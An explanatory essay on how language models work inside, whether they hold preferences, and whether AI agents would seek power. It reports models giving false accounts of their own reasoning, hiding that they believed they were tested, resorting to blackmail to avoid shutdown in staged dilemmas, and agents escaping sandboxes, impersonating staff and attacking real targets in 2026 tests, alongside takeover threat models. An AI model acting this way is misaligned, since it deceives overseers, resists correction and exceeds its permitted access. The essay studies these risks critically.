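In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, adds 36 and 59. Children learn to add the 6 and the 9, write down 5, carry the 1 and then add up the tens. The model instead worked along two routes at once. One estimated the answer at around 92, and the other used only the final digits to determine that the answer ends in 5. The model then combined the two results to get 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5.

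When the researchers asked the model how it had reached its answer, it described carrying the 1. This isn't quite a lie, because nothing in training forces the model's explanations to match its methods. It learned to explain sums from the explanations that people write, but it learned to do them because training rewarded correct answers.

Other models use methods even further from school arithmetic. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. A simplified version, with the digits 0 to 9 around a clock face, shows why that might be useful. Adding 9 to 6 moves the hand nine places on from 6, past 0 to 5, which is the last digit of 15. The clock face loses the number's overall size, but distance along the spring keeps track of it. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside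 a Neural Network* describes circular representations in the model Llama 3.1 8B, where a general-purpose addition mechanism can work out which month comes six months after August.

It is less clear that people should find this alien. People also do arithmetic in several ways, as the web essay *Rune article companion* points out. They remember that 7 × 8 is 56, but may do long division on paper and use a shortcut to work out a tip. They can also be poor at explaining their own choices. In an experiment published in 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when explaining their choice.

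Some processes inside Claude look quite familiar. The Anthropic researchers found that when it wrote a rhyming couplet, it had possible rhymes ready before starting the second line, as a human poet might. When they asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it arrived first at Texas and then at Austin. When they replaced Texas with California inside the model, it answered Sacramento. *Alignment Cuts Both Ways* (Degroot, 2026) suggests that finding concepts in a network may not be so different from finding the patterns of brain activity that correspond to ideas.

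People can't check a model's unfamiliar processes just by asking it about them. In another test, the model reported using a calculator to find the cosine of 23,423. It had no calculator, and the trace suggests that it guessed. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) offer a partial remedy in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They train one copy of a model to describe an internal state in words and a second copy to rebuild the state from the description alone. A description scores well only if it contains enough information to rebuild the state. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases where the model believed it was in a test but didn't say so. Because the training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, the researchers confirmed these cases by other means.

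### Strengths and weaknesses in odd places

A person's ability at one task is a fair guide to their ability at others. Someone who can draft a contract can almost certainly count the letters in a word. But in 2024, leading language models that could draft a contract could still miscount the r's in "strawberry". They processed text in chunks of several letters, so they didn't receive the letters individually.

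Some failures at addition have an equally odd cause. A model writes its answer from left to right, but carrying runs from right to left. In 147 + 255, the first digit of the answer depends on a carry that begins in the last column. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) found that models of every size it examined looked only one digit ahead. Such a model adds 4 + 5 in the middle column, gets 9, finds nothing to carry and starts its answer with a 3, although the correct total is 402. A model can avoid the problem by writing out its working or using a calculator, so these errors are better evidence of how it adds than of the hardest sums it can do.

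Invented references may have a similar explanation. According to the Anthropic tracing work, Claude 3.5 Haiku defaults to something like "I can't answer", and a familiar name switches that default off. When the researchers asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a member of their own team, the model replied that it didn't know of one. Asked the same about Andrej Karpathy, a much better-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he had not written. Karpathy's name was probably familiar enough to switch off the default, even though the model had no paper of his to name. People usually notice when they have heard of an author but read nothing by them.

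METR's uneven results for GPT-5 also suggest that how hard a task is for people is only a rough guide to how hard it will be for an AI system. Pachocki adds that, with current methods, abilities that are easy to measure generally improve faster than those that are hard to measure.

But part of this strange profile results from human decisions. Pachocki believes OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research if it concentrated on that, but says the company gives priority to automating AI research. Mowshowitz would prefer the opposite. Particular gaps also tend to close once developers notice them, as the one with "strawberry" did. Human abilities are uneven too, but we are familiar enough with them to know when to ask for a second opinion.

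### Do language models prefer anything?

A language model's goals are harder to trace than its arithmetic. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied goals through the choices models make. They assembled 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time and asked which state each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer.

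To turn these choices into a scale, they gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which measures how much its utility varies, and fitted them to the formula

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts the gap between two averages into a probability. The model should choose x half the time if the gap is zero, and about 84% of the time if the gap equals the square root it is divided by. The formula can fit a model's choices well only if those choices are reasonably consistent.

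One test of consistency is to look for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random choices would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. In the largest models the rate was below 1%. Larger models were also more decisive, and their choices fit a single scale better. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense". Some of their findings were disturbing, including cases where models valued themselves above humans.

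Critics of such surveys object that a model's preferences can shift with the wording. Mazeika and colleagues accept that framing affects answers, so they asked each question in both orders and pooled the results. Pooling stops the order from distorting the scale, but it can also hide how much the order mattered. Suppose a model always picks option A when it compares two particular outcomes, whichever outcome is listed first. Each outcome then wins half the time, so the model appears indifferent when it is really choosing by position. The forced choice also prevents a model from answering that it has no preference or that the question makes no sense.

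Even real consistency wouldn't make a model strange. A person who ranked 500 outcomes with so few contradictions would seem unusually sensible, and a model could get much of its ranking from what most writers treat as better or worse. Only the content of the ranking could be alien, and a preference for one's own kind is common among humans. These are also stated preferences, so a model's choice of property rights for AI systems over a parrot doesn't show that it would try to acquire property.

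### A character made from human writing

Language models could hardly predict human writing without learning many of the concepts that people use. Companies then train them to act as a particular character. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character the company wants and generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules. Rozenshtein (2026), in *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind*, notes that the document is more than 20,000 words long and ranks those whom Claude answers to, with Anthropic first, then the businesses that deploy it, then its users. Although his title calls this mind "alien", it would be strange to attempt the moral education of a mind that shared no concepts with its teachers.

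The Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub (2025) in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, considers most current models pretty well aligned. He asked whether he would choose the values of Claude 3 Opus or those of a median human, roughly as they would be after much more knowledge and reflection. He found the choice close and would probably pick Claude's. He is still very worried about future models.

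*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested how far the effects of character training extend. Anthropic's Claude 4 models had sometimes behaved badly in staged dilemmas. In one, a model learns that a man is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair, so it could blackmail him to survive. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that such behavior has a more familiar origin than an alien will. Safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat, with very little practice in using software tools. The researchers think the model therefore fell back on what it had learned from general text, including science fiction about dangerous AI, and treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story. It behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this account.

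Training on about 10,000 examples in which a model resists temptations similar to those in the test reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which a user faces a dilemma and the model gives advice, worked as well as the best training on near-copies of the test, despite looking very different from it. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

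A model that behaves better after giving advice and reading stories seems rather human, but other results are less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an attempt to shape a model with documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI. The effects of the bad documents tended to disappear after the model learned to reason, and the two kinds of document led to similar scores in realistic tests. But in Anthropic's experiments, the gains survived reinforcement learning. The companies used different models and materials, so the findings don't strictly contradict each other, but they suggest that success depends on details nobody understands well yet.

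In December, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had already seen signs of this. After training on staged dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never used blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than later models did. Even after training on the constitution, models described Claude's beliefs differently from their own.

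The evidence is consistent with models having a human-like character that is fairly dependable in situations close to their training and much less dependable elsewhere. In those other situations, that character might give way to another human-like one, such as the villain of a science-fiction story, or to something with no human counterpart. Tests on today's models can't rule out the second possibility for much more capable ones.

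### Which kinds of strangeness matter for power

An AI system with familiar goals could still be dangerous. Cortés had recognisably human ambitions, and he conquered the Aztec Empire. A system that learned ambition from human books might seek power for the same reasons people do, while one with a bizarre goal might need only a small supply of electricity. Strangeness makes a system's aims harder to predict, but it doesn't make them more ambitious unless power turns out to be useful for almost any goal.

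AI's odd mix of abilities matters more directly. Pachocki points out that AI can become very useful or very dangerous without matching every human ability, as long as it surpasses enough of them. He expects models to become superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and a model could do that while still writing mediocre essays. Anyone who waits for AI to equal people at everything before worrying about its power may wait too long. The same unevenness could hold a system back if, for example, it was poor at winning people's trust. But Pachocki expects some agents to get human help by bargaining, trickery or blackmail.

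An AI system's strange internal processes don't give it power by themselves, but they make it harder for people to supervise. Company directors who suspect a manager of fraud can question him, drawing on a lifetime's experience of how people behave when they are hiding something. That experience is a poor guide to a model whose explanation of an addition includes carrying the 1 when it didn't do so. The directors could look at the model's record instead, but a good record in familiar situations is weak evidence of what it would do with control of the company's bank account.

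## Would an agent with unknown goals seek power? A model and an objection

Nobody can yet say what goals training produces. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that we can still make one prediction about what a much more capable AI agent would do, because some things help with almost any final goal. Step 4 of the claim, that AI agents tend to gain power, depends heavily on this thesis, called instrumental convergence.

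Survival is the simplest example because, as Stuart Russell put it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. An agent also has a reason to protect its final goals. If it wants as many paperclips as possible (Bostrom's stock example), it would rather not be changed to want as few as possible, because the world would then probably end up with fewer paperclips. The usual list also includes resources, information, greater intelligence and a wide range of options. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) observes that many if not all of these are forms of power. He then asks how much anyone can prove about an agent's interest in power without knowing what the agent wants.

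### A random agent and two options

Tarsney represents the agent's situation as a decision tree. The agent chooses at some branching points, and chance decides at the others with fixed probabilities. Every path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. A strategy specifies what the agent does wherever it has a choice. Each strategy gives every outcome a probability, and Tarsney calls this set of probabilities a lottery. A utility function represents the agent's final goals by scoring each outcome between 0 and 1. The agent picks the strategy with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the outcomes' scores weighted by their probabilities.

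Tarsney draws the agent's utility function at random to represent ignorance about its goals. His main assumption is symmetry, meaning that if two outcomes swap scores, the new utility function is as likely as the old one, so no outcome is favored in advance. He also doesn't rule out any pattern of scores, but he gives zero probability to agents that score everything equally, because they would have no goals. He doesn't assume that the scores are independent or evenly spread between 0 and 1.

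A small example shows what symmetry can do. Suppose that option A leads to a single outcome, such as the agent being off for good, and option B leaves the agent a free choice among k other outcomes. The agent takes B whenever its favourite among all k + 1 outcomes is one of B's. Under symmetry, each outcome is equally likely to be the favourite, so

P(agent prefers B) = k / (k + 1)

With two outcomes behind B, the probability is 2/3. With a hundred, it is 100/101, or about 99%. In this example, the agent prefers B only because its favourite outcome is probably there, and it has no desire for power or fear of death.

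The example assumes that choosing B carries no penalty, that the agent is certain to get whichever of B's outcomes it chooses, that its goals will be the same when it makes that choice, and that no two outcomes tie for first place. The symmetry assumption is the most open to doubt. A company that has spent months training a system to accept being switched off hopes to have made it much more likely to prefer option A.

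### What counts as power

In Tarsney's model, one position gives an agent more power than another if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of lotteries. He defines "wider" in four ways. The simplest is inclusion, where the stronger position offers every lottery the weaker one does, plus at least one more. Survival roughly fits this definition, because a running agent can usually do nothing and get the same results as if somebody had switched it off. Interiority is more demanding because the stronger position must extend the agent's range in every direction. An all-purpose resource such as money might do this. The other two definitions apply the same tests after relabelling the outcomes, so that it doesn't matter which particular outcomes the agent can reach.

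He also distinguishes three strengths of convergence. Power is a weakly convergent goal if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the stronger position as the weaker one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the stronger position, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1. Each definition must hold for every way of generating the random goals that meets his conditions.

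| Definition of power | What the stronger position offers | Strength of convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | All the weaker position's lotteries, and more | Strict |
| Interiority | A wider range in every direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | As for inclusion, after relabelling outcomes | Weak only |
| Permuted interiority | As for interiority, after relabelling outcomes | Strict |

The choice between A and B falls under permuted inclusion, because A's outcome isn't one of B's until we swap their labels. This guarantees only that the agent is at least as likely to choose B as A. Tarsney gives an example in which extra options make no difference. An agent can go up and get outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Or it can go down and choose between two lotteries, one with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Going down offers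 more choice, but both lotteries there make outcome 2 more likely than outcome 1. The agent therefore goes down only if it prefers outcome 2 to outcome 1, and there is an even chance that it does.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has objected that results like these can be trivial. If power just means being able to pursue your ends without giving anything up, then of course it's useful. Tarsney replies that his results also imply that any agent with goals would accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach a position that is stronger in the sense of interiority. He concedes that real choices rarely meet his stricter definitions, because almost every action rules out some options.

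### Positions that power can't rank

Tarsney proves that no single scale can both rank any two positions by power and predict which one a random agent would choose.

His proof compares a veto with a boost when there are ten possible outcomes. With the veto, the agent rules out any one outcome and gets each of the other nine with probability 1/9. With the boost, it raises one outcome's probability to 3/12, and the other nine have 1/12 each. An agent that is easy to please might score one outcome at 0 and the rest at 1, so it would prefer the veto, which gives it an expected utility of 1 rather than 11/12. An agent that is hard to please might score one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, so it would prefer the boost, which gives it 1/4 rather than 1/9. Symmetry allows a population made up almost entirely of either type, so we can't infer from symmetry which position a random agent is more likely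 to choose.

Many real decisions probably look like this. An AI agent that copied itself to a computer outside its company's control would be harder to switch off, but it might lose the trust of the people who give it work and money. Whether it would have more power overall depends on what it wants to do next.

The ambiguity mostly disappears when an agent could get absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Such an agent could rule out whatever it hates and guarantee whatever it loves, so both types would want such power. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive, unless the agent's other prospects are already very good or the attempt would require too great a sacrifice. Tarsney contrasts this with a world like today's, in which even the most powerful people can't hope for absolute power and pursuing power can mean giving up a quiet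 private life. He thinks instrumental convergence may be of relatively little help in predicting what AI agents will do in that world.

So the model supports a conditional version of step 4, in which the prediction is strongest for agents that are already close to overwhelming power. It is less informative about how agents would get that close. Tarsney doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random, and an agent can gain power in his sense without anyone else losing any.

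### Wanting money and robbing banks

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that even a true thesis about the usefulness of power would leave most of the argument for catastrophe unproved. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that he thinks people run together:

1. Power would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
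3. They would be likely to pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

In his well-known statement of instrumental convergence, Bostrom asserts the first claim and infers the second from it. Thorstad objects that the first claim is about goals, while the second is about agents, which usually have several goals at once. Money would help him achieve many of his own aims, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He might occasionally compromise on these values, but he wouldn't abandon them for a large gain.

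The step from the second claim to the third is even larger. Thorstad hopes to receive his salary every month, and in that sense he pursues power, as most people do. Far fewer people would rob a bank, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. He thinks this is partly because most people find the prospect rather unappealing, and not only because they expect to fail.

The bank example is consistent with Tarsney's mathematics. A utility function scores whole outcomes, and an outcome in which Thorstad is rich and a cashier is traumatised can score lower than one in which neither is true. But it does challenge treating an agent's goals as a random draw, since Thorstad's scruples come from his upbringing and his society. For the example to apply to an AI system, training would have to give the system scruples about as strong and dependable as his.

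Thorstad may also overestimate people's reluctance to take power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, think it plausible that many humans would take control of humanity if they could do so securely. Hernán Cortés, for example, was willing to rule other people's countries. The argument doesn't need most agents to be like him, because a single agent with the ability and opportunity might be enough.

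Defenders of the argument for catastrophe often reply that misaligned systems would, by definition, lack the right scruples. Thorstad answers that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI system that placed slightly too much value on humans drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. A catastrophe requires a system that gives far too little weight to human disempowerment, or one that values something else so much that human disempowerment hardly matters by comparison.

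Thorstad doesn't think the standard examples of misalignment come close to that. In one, researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys started collecting keys and ignoring the chests. These systems were very simple, and he sees little reason to expect the same mistakes from a system that has learned from text on nearly every area of human knowledge.

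### How much a chatbot's answer proves

To support that last point, Thorstad tried a scenario of Russell's on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Russell imagines a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives every living person tumours so that it can test treatments on them. Thorstad told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer with the same goal, and asked whether it would consider doing this. It refused, replying that it would want to end suffering rather than cause more. It also rejected his proposal to collect keys and ignore the chests.

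This is a good reply to Russell's story as he tells it. People now give AI systems goals in ordinary language, and the systems usually understand the unstated limits. Thorstad also makes his own case harder by choosing a model he calls far from the best, and newer models understand instructions better.

But a model's answer in a chat is weak evidence of what it will do in the middle of a long task, when nobody asks whether the next step is acceptable. Claude models resorted to blackmail in some of Anthropic's staged dilemmas, although any of them could have explained why blackmail is wrong. OpenAI had a similar problem with a model it built to work alone for very long periods. The model disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture, but during limited internal use it also behaved in unwanted ways that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on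 the behavior it had seen, strengthened the safeguards and restored access.

In a more serious case in July 2026, AI agents that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing for hacking ability targeted real people and organisations. Willison (2026) quotes the institute's technical paper, which reports 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 runs of two tests. The agents' attempts against these targets failed, and the institute knows of no harm. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute runs such tests under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary use.

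These cases weaken Thorstad's evidence more than his conclusion. They show that a model with a good grasp of ethics can still act badly. Thorstad had quoted GPT-4o to suggest that this was unlikely. None of the cases involves an attempt to disempower humanity, so his third claim still lacks direct support.

### Turner's theorem and the sheep

Thorstad also criticizes a 2021 mathematical result by Alexander Turner and four colleagues. The agent in their model moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each, with later rewards counting for less. In a typical example, the agent can start by going into the room on the left, going into the room on the right, or shutting down. The shutdown state leads only to itself. The room on the right contains two states, and the agent can stay in either or move between them.

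Turner and colleagues take any set of rewards and consider every way of shuffling them among the states. They prove that going right is the best move under at least as many of these shuffles as shutting down is. In a simplified version, the agent can end up either off or in one of two spots in the right-hand room. If the rewards are 1, 2 and 3, there are six ways to assign them. The highest reward is assigned to shutdown in two of these and to a spot in the room in the other four. An agent that cares about where it ends up therefore goes right in two-thirds of cases, as it does for k = 2. Turner and colleagues conjecture from their results that agents which plan far ahead will tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents.

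Thorstad's first objection is that the theorem is about agents that avoid being switched off, whereas the argument for catastrophe depends on agents that try to disempower people. An agent might want to stay on so that it can save the whales. Avoiding shutdown would make an AI system harder to stop if it were already trying to take over, but it wouldn't give the system a reason to try.

The second objection supposes that the designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can wander among but never leave. In each one it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem now favours going there over entering either room. Taken at face value, this means that designers could easily solve the problem by adding enough harmless states. A more natural response is that a clever agent would see that all of Dreamland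 is much the same and treat it like being off, but in that case the number of states was never a good guide to what the agent would do.

Dreamland is also a problem for the example with options A and B. We could divide A's single outcome into 200 by the pattern left in the agent's memory when it shuts off. B would then have 100 of the 300 outcomes, and the probability of choosing it would fall from 100/101 to 1/3, although nothing important has changed. A sensible agent would give all 200 nearly the same score, which breaks the symmetry assumption. The 99% is therefore not a forecast about real systems. A defender could say that agents with any interest in the world outside their computers would still find B more useful, and I think most readers would agree, but this adds an assumption about the agents' goals.

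Thorstad's third objection is that shuffling somebody's values doesn't tell us much about that person. A man might score helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we swapped the numbers, he would become a robber. If we added blackmail and murder to his options, most shuffles would favour a crime, but he would be no more likely to commit one. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, has similarly argued that although most arrangements of car parts don't form a working car, this is no reason to expect that a particular car won't start.

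The car comparison works because factories build cars reliably. AI training is less reliable, especially in situations unlike those it covered. So Thorstad's example of himself at the kerb may be too optimistic about an AI system's goals, though treating those goals as a random draw is too pessimistic.

### When a takeover would be worth trying

In an essay written after his 2021 report, Carlsmith admits that he had left the idea of instrumental convergence too vague. Showing that an AI system has some incentive to seek power does not establish that it will, because it might have stronger incentives not to.

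Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) compares an AI system's best plan for a takeover with its best harmless alternative. His later essay applies this comparison to an employee who is considering hacking into her company's payment system. She would weigh how satisfied she is with her honest salary, how much she wants the money, whether she minds stealing, how likely she is to succeed and what would happen if she got caught. An AI system would face the same five considerations, and instrumental convergence mainly concerns how much it wants what it could take.

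Older arguments for AI risk tend to assume a system so capable that it could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. Failure would then be too unlikely to deter it. Scruples would also matter less, because a system that won't lie or kill could probably find a way to take over that doesn't count as lying or killing by its own definitions. So even a slight preference for power would be enough to motivate a takeover. Bostrom once imagined an AI, told to make at least one paperclip, that takes over the world so it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. Carlsmith finds the silliness of this example instructive because it shows how little effort and risk Bostrom thinks a takeover would involve.

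The example with options A and B can show how much this matters. Let option B now be an attempted takeover that succeeds with probability s and leaves the agent with the worst possible score, 0, if it fails. Let the harmless option offer a free choice among m outcomes instead of just one. If the scores are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, then

P(agent attempts a takeover) = s^m × k / (k + m)

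Suppose that a successful takeover would let the agent choose among a hundred outcomes, while behaving well would let it choose among ten. If success is certain, 91% of random agents attempt the takeover. If the chance of success is 90%, 32% do, and if it is 50%, fewer than 0.1% do. The best of ten outcomes scores about 0.9 out of 1 on average, so most agents would risk a lot for a small gain. The exact numbers depend on scores being evenly spread and on failure being the worst possible outcome, but even a small risk of failure can deter many agents that have a good alternative.

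Power may also be less useful to an agent with little time. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not be able to get extra computers and use them before the deadline. Carlsmith sees commercial demand for systems that pursue goals over years, such as helping a company to grow, but no strong commercial case for goals with no time limit. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are more worried. They argue that there are strong incentives to build AI with open-ended goals, and that extreme power would serve a goal like "maximise pleasure" much better than moderate power would, but would make little difference to a goal like "have fun tonight".

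Carlsmith's approach suggests two ways to prevent a takeover. AI companies can try to shape what their systems want, and they can try to make a takeover difficult and keep honest work a good option. The second could work even when the first has partly failed. Societies already use both methods against crime, teaching children that stealing is wrong and putting locks on doors.

Preventing AI systems from taking power becomes harder as they get more capable. Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent agent could take over easily if progress is very fast. He hopes that slightly weaker AI systems will help guard against this. But people who depend on some AI agents to restrain others lose that protection if the agents cooperate with each other, or if each of them stops following instructions.

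### What agents did in 2026

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent training on a search task found a gap in its restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The agent was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web. OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that its monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The company stopped the training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that work resumed on 1 October, after 11 days.

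Epoch AI had a similar problem the following month. Its *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) describes three events during an outside organisation's alignment evaluation in which agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated members of its staff. The agents did not obtain any private data.

Both cases fit the modest part of instrumental convergence. Internet access helps an agent search, and a false identity helps it get past people, so it isn't surprising that agents with quite different tasks would try them. The cases also show that an agent may seek such things without being told to, and when its makers have tried to prevent it.

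These cases reveal much less about final goals. None of these agents needed to want power for its own sake or to plan beyond its immediate task. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed mainly interested in how the test they were taking would score them. That goal is narrow, and training on scores could easily explain it, but it was enough to make the agents attack another company.

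Some incidents may reflect confusion more than ambition. The security firm Irregular made up a company as the target for a hacking test and later discovered that the name matched a real web domain. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that models stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs but tried to get into the real domain in a handful. A model that makes this mistake is not obviously seeking anything except its assigned target. It would be more worrying if an agent kept access that its task no longer required, or saved some for later, because only an agent with longer-term goals would have much use for it.

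## Counting AI agents: from Karnofsky's estimate to Epoch AI's

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, thinks AI systems could take over the world without superhuman ability if there were enough of them. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, he supposes that AI only reaches human ability. He asks readers to imagine a huge, fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. He argues that anyone who would find that alarming should also worry about an equally large population of AI systems, even though they have no bodies.

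### One training run's worth of copies

Karnofsky's estimate relies on the fact that training a model takes far more computing power than running it. A company that has just trained a model still has the computers, so it can use them to run copies of it.

He measures computing in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as adding two numbers. Drawing on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he assumes that the first human-level system takes 10^30 FLOP to train and 10^14 FLOP per second to run. Dividing one by the other gives

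10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

The same computing power could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is about 6% of the world's roughly 5 billion people of working age (Karnofsky gives 5 to 10%). The copies would outnumber Google's staff by more than a thousand to one, and the American armed forces, including reserves, by more than a hundred to one. Karnofsky expects the number to grow, because copies that did paid work could earn money to rent more computers, and others could look for ways to run more copies on each computer.

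Karnofsky's result depends on the ratio between two numbers that nobody has measured. For GPT-4, that ratio gave far fewer copies. The essay *Counting AGIs* quotes an estimate that OpenAI could have run about 300,000 in parallel, each producing ten words a second. This is about a thousandth of Karnofsky's figure. His arithmetic is correct, but he imagines a system that needs tens of thousands of times as much training as GPT-4 probably did. If human-level AI arrives with less training than that, it may start with a smaller population.

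The number of computers used in one training run is also a rather arbitrary basis for an estimate. A company with a human-level system could rent many more, unless its rivals had already taken them. Later estimates therefore start from the chips that exist or that factories are about to make.

### The formula, and OpenAI's workforce in 2025

All of these estimates are versions of one formula:

W = (C / c) × s × h

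C is the available computing capacity, and c is the amount one agent uses while it runs. Dividing C by c gives the number of concurrent agents, those that can run at the same time. Multiplying that number by an agent's speed (s) and working hours (h), both relative to a person's, gives W, the number of people who would get through the same amount of work, provided that the agents can do the work at all.

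An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, against 40 for a full-time employee, so h is 4.2. Speed can make a bigger difference. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario that Kokotajlo co-wrote, projected that a leading company would run about a million copies at 50 times human speed on 6% of its computing power. Those copies would do as much thinking as 50 million people working nonstop, or 210 million working full time.

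Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, worked through a version of the formula for Epoch AI. They used tokens, the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes. A daily total of tokens already reflects speed and hours, so the calculation becomes a single division:

workers = tokens OpenAI can produce in a day / tokens that match one person's working day

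Denain and colleagues estimated OpenAI's daily tokens in two ways. The company had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) for running models, enough for about 10^25 FLOP a day. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, which allows roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. An estimate from actual use was similar. ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for software that calls the model directly, that comes to 20 trillion tokens. They settled on a median of 19 trillion.

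The number of tokens in a person's working day is harder to estimate. People think at about 380 words a minute, which comes to about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. But a token from GPT-5 may represent more or less work than a token of human thought, so the researchers also used METR's tests, in which GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to a million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour. A third method, which other forecasters have used, is to divide the available computing power by that of a human brain.

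| What counts as one worker | Needed per day | Workers OpenAI could run |
|---|---|---|
| Human thinking speed | 240,000 tokens | 80 million |
| METR's software tasks | 800,000 to 8 million tokens | 2.4 to 24 million |
| A brain's supposed computing power | 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP | 100,000 |

The brain method gives such a low number because it assumes that every AI worker needs as much computation as a human brain, which it puts at 10^15 FLOP per second. GPT-5 would need hundreds of times less to produce tokens at the speed of human thought: roughly 1 to 5 trillion FLOP per second for about eight tokens a second. Nobody knows the brain's figure precisely, and with Karnofsky's estimate of 10^14, the count rises to about a million.

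The low estimate could still be right for systems that can do everything a person can do. If each one needs as much computing as a brain, OpenAI's 2025 hardware could have run only about 100,000 of them. The larger estimates apply only to tasks that GPT-5 could already do.

Denain and colleagues combined the two token methods into a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Their summary instead gives "tens of millions". They also describe the brain-based count of 100,000 as about 500 times smaller than their own, but 7 million is only about 70 times larger. A count 500 times larger would be 50 million, which fits the summary, so the summary figure and the 500-fold comparison may both be left over from an earlier version of the calculation. The interval includes both totals, but the published calculation supports 7 million.

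### Memory, and the estimate for 2027

A year later, Epoch AI's *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimated how many agents could run at once on all the AI hardware that the world's supply of memory chips would allow from 2025 through 2027. Li and Bye count every session that runs without a break as one agent, and they have in mind the sort of model that powers software-writing products such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. For the most capable models, the estimate is 33 to 171 million, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. The rise from 7 million doesn't measure a year's growth, because the earlier figure was for one company and counted human-equivalent workers.

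The estimate starts with high-bandwidth memory, a fast kind of memory that AI chips need, because it is in short supply. Li and Bye projected shipments of this memory and worked out how many of Nvidia's GB300 chips those shipments could equip. They then multiplied that number by the number of agents one chip can run.

Memory limits that second number too. Each time a model writes a token, it uses everything in the session so far. To avoid repeating old calculations, the chips store some results for every earlier token. All the sessions on a rack of chips can share one copy of the model, but each needs its own stored results, which take up a lot of memory when an agent has worked for hours.

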